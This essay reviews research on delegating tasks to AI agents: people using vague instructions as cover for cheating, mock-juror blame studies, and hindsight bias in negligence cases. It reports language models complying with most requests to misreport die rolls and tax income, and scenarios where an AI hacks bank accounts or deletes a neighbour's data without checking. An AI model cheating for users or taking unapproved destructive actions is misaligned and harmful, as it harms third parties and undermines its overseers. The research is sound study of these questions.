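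The lowest figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would have been counted as dishonest six times out of seven. But random choice can't explain the whole result, because between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose the maximum-profit setting, and the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

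It is less clear that people seek out vagueness in order to cheat. About half of participants delegated whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the method was vague. These two experiments show that people exploit a vague method when they have one. A supplementary study gives better evidence that people look for a helper who will cheat. Participants saw how various agents had reported earlier rolls, and preferred the dishonest agents. They were also more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

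People did much the same before AI agents existed. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another who has no say. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* recounts that when players could appoint an agent to decide for them, they tended to choose the agents who would give away the least, and donations fell. Delegating let players keep more money without making a selfish offer themselves.

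That paper's own experiment had the opposite result. It used a game in which everyone in a group risks a loss unless together they contribute enough. So delegating to a machine doesn't always make people behave worse, and what they stand to gain from behaving badly probably matters a good deal.

### What people ask for in their own words

A later experiment by Köbis and colleagues is closer to the position of office managers, who type sentences. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for the dice task in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot, then said which numbers they had wanted the agent to report. Based on those answers, 25% of the instructions called for some cheating. This is about the same as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial, even though participants could be as vague as they liked. They asked the chatbot to cheat about as often as they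 asked a person.

Other people who read the same instructions classed more of them as dishonest (40%). The difference was in requests for partial cheating, which readers found in 25% of the instructions and writers admitted to in only 10%. Some writers may have understated what they wanted, or some readers may have seen hints that weren't there. A court reading "cut our cloud bill" after an accident would also have difficulty working out what the manager had wanted, and it would have no record of the manager's private intentions.

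The researchers repeated the experiment with a task closer to everyday life. The 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers and then told an agent how much of it to declare, knowing that a 35% tax on declared income would go to the Red Cross. This time, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%.

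### Whether the agent refuses

People who hint at something improper also need a helper who will do it. In the same research, human volunteers and AI models carried out the instructions that participants had written. Both nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied 42% of the time in the dice task and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax task, people complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%. The people who refused did so even though they could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted.

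Further tests of the dice task used four models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The researchers then tried adding three messages:

- a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity;
- a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest; and
- a flat ban on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances.

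They put each message either in the background instructions that a company gives its model or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The other three models mostly kept cheating under five of them, and became mostly honest only when the flat ban came at the end of the user's request. A ban placed there does little to stop dishonest users, who are unlikely to add it, but it could help honest ones. This fits the evidence that agents usually respect limits that users spell out.

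The newest of the four models, Llama 3.3, came out in December 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent on sale in late 2026 would cheat. The human refusal rates are more likely to still apply, and they weaken the analogy between AI agents and contractors. A human letting agent might well have refused to send threats if the landlord had hinted that the tenant should go.

### Haste or cover

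These experiments show that some people use a vague instruction to get a result they would be embarrassed to ask for, but not that most people who give vague instructions do this.

In the dice task, cheating was the only way to earn more than 35 cents. The dial also put profit and accuracy at opposite ends, so anyone who moved it could see what they were giving up. By contrast, a cloud bill can be cut honestly, and the office manager's instruction presents no trade-off between savings and a customer's records. People also leave things out because they haven't thought of them, as the toothpaste shoppers did.

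Suppose one user in twenty wants something improper done, and all of them give vague instructions. Suppose half of the other users are also vague, to save time. Out of 1,000 users, 50 would be using vagueness as cover and 475 would be in a hurry, so fewer than one vague instruction in ten would come from a user with bad intent. The figures are invented, but most vague instructions would still be innocent whenever honest users far outnumber the others and are often vague.

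The Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives the example of a ride-sharing app whose pricing algorithm urged drivers to relocate, which created an artificial shortage of cars and pushed up fares. The institute thinks that probably nobody told the system to cheat, and that it was pursuing a loosely defined profit goal. If so, the company may have been careless without being dishonest.

Other evidence usually reveals more about a user's intentions than the wording of an instruction does. A user who refused to hear details, or who could only have got the result by harming somebody, is much less believable when they claim they were just being brief.

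### Asking an AI for money

Krook's imaginary user typed "make me lots of money" and came back to find a pyramid scheme. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, put a similar case to members of the public in Britain and the United States. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI hacked into bank accounts, then rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the two scores did not have to add up to 100.

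| Story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | How far the user could foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 86.7 | 47.4 | 81.0 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | 41.3 |

Leaving the method open reduced the user's blame by 37 points. This large reduction seems right if the user in the second story had no idea that the AI might break the law. But readers still gave that user a score of about 50 for an ordinary request, and almost the same score to the user in the third story, who hadn't even set the goal. Some of this blame must therefore come from something other than the vague instruction, perhaps from starting the AI at all.

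Later experiments in the series changed the story in ways that shouldn't affect how much blame the user deserves. One added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Ratings of the user fell significantly, although this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. Another experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2 and the foreseeability score from 42 to 18, even though the user had typed the same request in both versions and most agents are language models with tools attached.

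In a lawsuit, then, a user's lawyer might help the client a good deal just by explaining to the jury how the software is built. The lawyer would also want the developer in the courtroom. Nguyen and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite earlier work by Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

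### The restaurant's slow website

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the case closest to the dental software firm's. The researchers recruited 199 Americans with university degrees as mock jurors and taught them a simplified version of negligence, including the test of what a reasonable observer could foresee. Each juror then judged two of four accidents.

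In one of these, an electronics shop owner and a neighbouring restaurant owner share a server. The shop owner manages it, doesn't label the files, and ignores two emails recommending a free backup. The restaurant owner gives an AI the password and types "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" without mentioning the shop's data. The AI finds that the server is full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of the orders were the shop's, and it loses $100,000.

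The jurors first divided the fault among the shop owner, the restaurant owner, the company that built and ran the AI, and the AI itself. The AI received some of the fault in 37% of the judgments on this case. One juror assigned 65% to the AI and none to its developer, because the AI had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first".

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. On average, the jurors assigned 41.2% to the shop owner and divided the rest between the restaurant owner and the developer. In one group of 51 jurors, a third put the shop owner's share between 50% and 70%. In American states that bar claimants who are at least half to blame, the shop owner would have recovered nothing under those jurors' allocations.

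Despite that result, a jury would probably find the clinic much less to blame than the shop owner. The shop owner was in charge of the server and had turned down a free backup, so in those respects the shop was more like the dental software firm than like the clinic. The clinic had trusted the firm with its records and gone on holiday.

In 71 of 97 judgments (73%) across the four accidents, at least some of the fault that jurors had first given to the AI went to the user or the victim. One might expect it to pass to the developer instead, as an employee's fault passes to the employer under vicarious liability.

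Three jurors in another case, about a leaked manuscript, show the range. Each started by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the developer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

| Juror | Victim | Developer | User | What the juror did with the AI's 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | Gave it all to the developer |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Shared it in proportion to the existing fault |
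| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | Raised the victim and the user, and lowered the developer |

If each party pays only its own share of a $100,000 loss, juror C's division of fault would leave the victim $15,000 and the user $10,000 worse off than juror A's. Juror B's approach is harder to criticize, because American courts often divide an insolvent defendant's share in the same way. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this proportional sharing, the victim or the user still received extra fault in 27% of the judgments. Blaming the machine can therefore cost a user money once a court explains that the machine can't pay.

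Before dividing the fault, the jurors answered questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. When two parties had both caused harm unintentionally, the one with more of these features received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% expected by chance. People seem to look for the person who should and could have prevented the accident, which is fairly close to the test in negligence law.

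Neither this experiment nor Carro and Lagnado's varied whether the user took precautions. No participant read a version in which the restaurant owner had first asked for a list of files, or one in which the user who wanted money had told the AI to stay within the law. The results therefore don't show how much credit people would give a careful user.

### When a person could have stepped in

The restaurant owner wasn't watching the AI, but research on self-driving cars covers people who were supposed to watch the machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One drove, while the other monitored the driving and could override it.

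When a human and a machine shared control of a car and only one made a mistake, people blamed the one that made it. When the one driving made a mistake and the one monitoring failed to correct it, people blamed the human more than the machine, regardless of which was driving. The machine also received less blame than when it drove alone. In one experiment, its blame score was 75.6 when it made a mistake driving alone and 59.5 when it made the same mistake with a human monitor.

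The difference varied widely between experiments. The human received about 17 points more than the machine in each of the first two, and 11 points more when the crash appeared in a realistic news story. With the same kind of story and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the human still received more, but by under 3 points, a gap that would rarely decide a case.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found the reverse when it compared automated cars with human drivers. People took account of how difficult the situation was, but still blamed the automated cars more. The two findings are compatible if observers mainly look for a human who had a chance to prevent the crash, since there is one when control is shared but not when the car drives itself. On that reading, the office manager would attract more blame for missing the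 deletion while watching the agent's log than for being out at lunch, though that is a poor reason to leave the agent unsupervised.

When doctors use AI but make the final decision themselves, mock jurors pay close attention to whether they followed its advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found that people judged a doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. Doctors got no similar benefit from rejecting advice to depart from standard treatment. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient when a radiologist missed something that an AI had detected than when the AI had missed it too. An AI's warning can therefore count heavily against the person who overrules it, which matters for an office manager who clicks "continue" after an agent reports that a database may still be in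 use.

### Punishing the person who delegated

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used real money instead of blame ratings, which cost the rater nothing. Participants in the laboratory had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether to submit their own answers or an agent's, knowing that the result would affect another participant's pay. For some the agent was another person in the room, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to be exactly as accurate as the people there. The participant whose pay was at stake could then reward or punish the one who had made the choice.

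When things went badly, people who had delegated to a machine were treated significantly more leniently than people who had delegated to another person, but the choice made no difference when things went well. The algorithm was just as accurate as the humans, so choosing it was no more sensible than choosing a person. The harmed participants seem to have seen a machine's failure as more like bad luck.

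The result extends older findings about delegation between people. Feier and colleagues cite experiments by the economist Urs Fischbacher and others in which decision-makers sometimes escaped blame by delegating, and often delegated for that reason. In later experiments, delegating could reduce blame even when the delegate was effectively powerless, or when delegating itself guaranteed an unfair outcome.

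Not all experiments find that relying on a machine rather than a person protects people from blame. Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, studied people who behaved selfishly after taking advice. Observers thought those who had followed an AI's advice were more responsible than those who had followed a person's, but punished both groups equally. Someone who takes advice still makes the decision, so they may be less able to shift blame than someone who delegates to an agent that acts alone.

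Delegating to an AI doesn't in itself seem to offend people. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants played games in which a language model sometimes made the other player's decisions. They were no less generous when that player had chosen to use the model than when the researchers had assigned it at random, and they generally thought it appropriate to delegate openly. If the dental software firm's customers are angry, it will probably be about the lost records, not the use of an agent.

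### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

In nearly all these experiments on blame, the participants already knew that somebody had been hurt. That knowledge can distort judgment in two ways. Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. In an experiment by Baron and Hershey (1988), people thought less of a surgeon's decision to operate when they learned that the patient had died than when they learned that the patient had survived, although the odds beforehand were the same. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an event was always likely once it has happened.

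Hindsight bias is a particular problem in negligence cases, because juries must judge a risk as it looked before the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with a scenario in which a city had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of the people asked to make the decision in advance thought the precaution was needed. Others were told that the city had gone without it and a flood had happened, and more than half of them judged the city negligent. Instructing people to ignore hindsight didn't noticeably help.

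Under the Hand formula, a mistaken estimate could change the verdict on the dental software firm. The firm could reasonably go without a $50 backup when its better agent had narrow access, because a wrong deletion happened only once in 20,000 jobs, for an expected loss of $10 a job. A juror who has just heard about the clinic's lost records may find that rate hard to believe. If the juror puts the chance at one in 1,000, the expected loss rises to $200 and the firm looks negligent. Any estimate above one in 4,000 would reverse the verdict. The firm's best protection would be a record of the agent's failure rate made before the accident.

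The same problem affects the ratings of foreseeability in Carro and Lagnado's study. Readers gave the user who asked for money a score of about 42, but they all knew that the AI had then hacked a bank. The study had no comparison group that read only the instruction and estimated how likely the AI was to break the law, so there is no way to tell how much of the score is due to hindsight.

Feier and colleagues did include good outcomes, and found the difference between human and machine agents only after bad ones. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) compared warning systems in cars and found that people held an AI-powered system, but not a mechanical one, partly responsible for what happened. People gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver had one.

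### What a jury would do and what a user deserves

Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers of shared-control cars when a human also made a mistake, so they suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. They acknowledge that the crashes in their study were imaginary, and that emotional details and press coverage would influence reactions to a real one.

The experiments are also an uncertain guide to lawsuits over AI agents. Real jurors hear evidence from both sides and have to agree on a verdict, whereas the participants judged alone after reading a short account. Most claims settle before trial, although lawyers' guesses about juries affect the settlement terms. In England, judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury. The experiments are therefore most useful to an American firm that wants to know how the public might see its case. They suggest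 the firm would do better if it had given the AI an open-ended goal than if it had ordered the harmful act.

The worry that jurors will adjust percentages of fault to get the result they want may be exaggerated. Nguyen and colleagues showed mock jurors how each division of fault would affect the victim's compensation, and only 10 of 258 judgments then crossed a legal threshold. One juror did lower the shop owner's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for the claim to succeed, and gave the same reasons as before.

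These findings don't show how much blame a user deserves. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, an ethical analysis, argues that a person can legitimately be held responsible for failing to prevent an accident only if we can actually expect them to foresee the danger and prevent it. It adds that when the state condemns someone as a wrongdoer, the condemnation has to be true. Public opinion doesn't always meet that standard. As Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) put it in their title, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. People expect drivers to take over at once when the automation fails, although drivers often find this difficult.

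People can also judge users too leniently. Awad and colleagues suggest that motorists might learn to drive so that any blame falls on the machine, for instance by not correcting its mistakes. Feier's participants had apparently not learned to shift blame this way, since they delegated to the algorithm no more often than to people, even though the algorithm would have protected them better. Users of AI agents may notice this protection sooner. If courts followed the ratings in Carro and Lagnado's study without asking what the user had privately intended, someone who wanted a bank hacked would have good reason to type only "make me some money".
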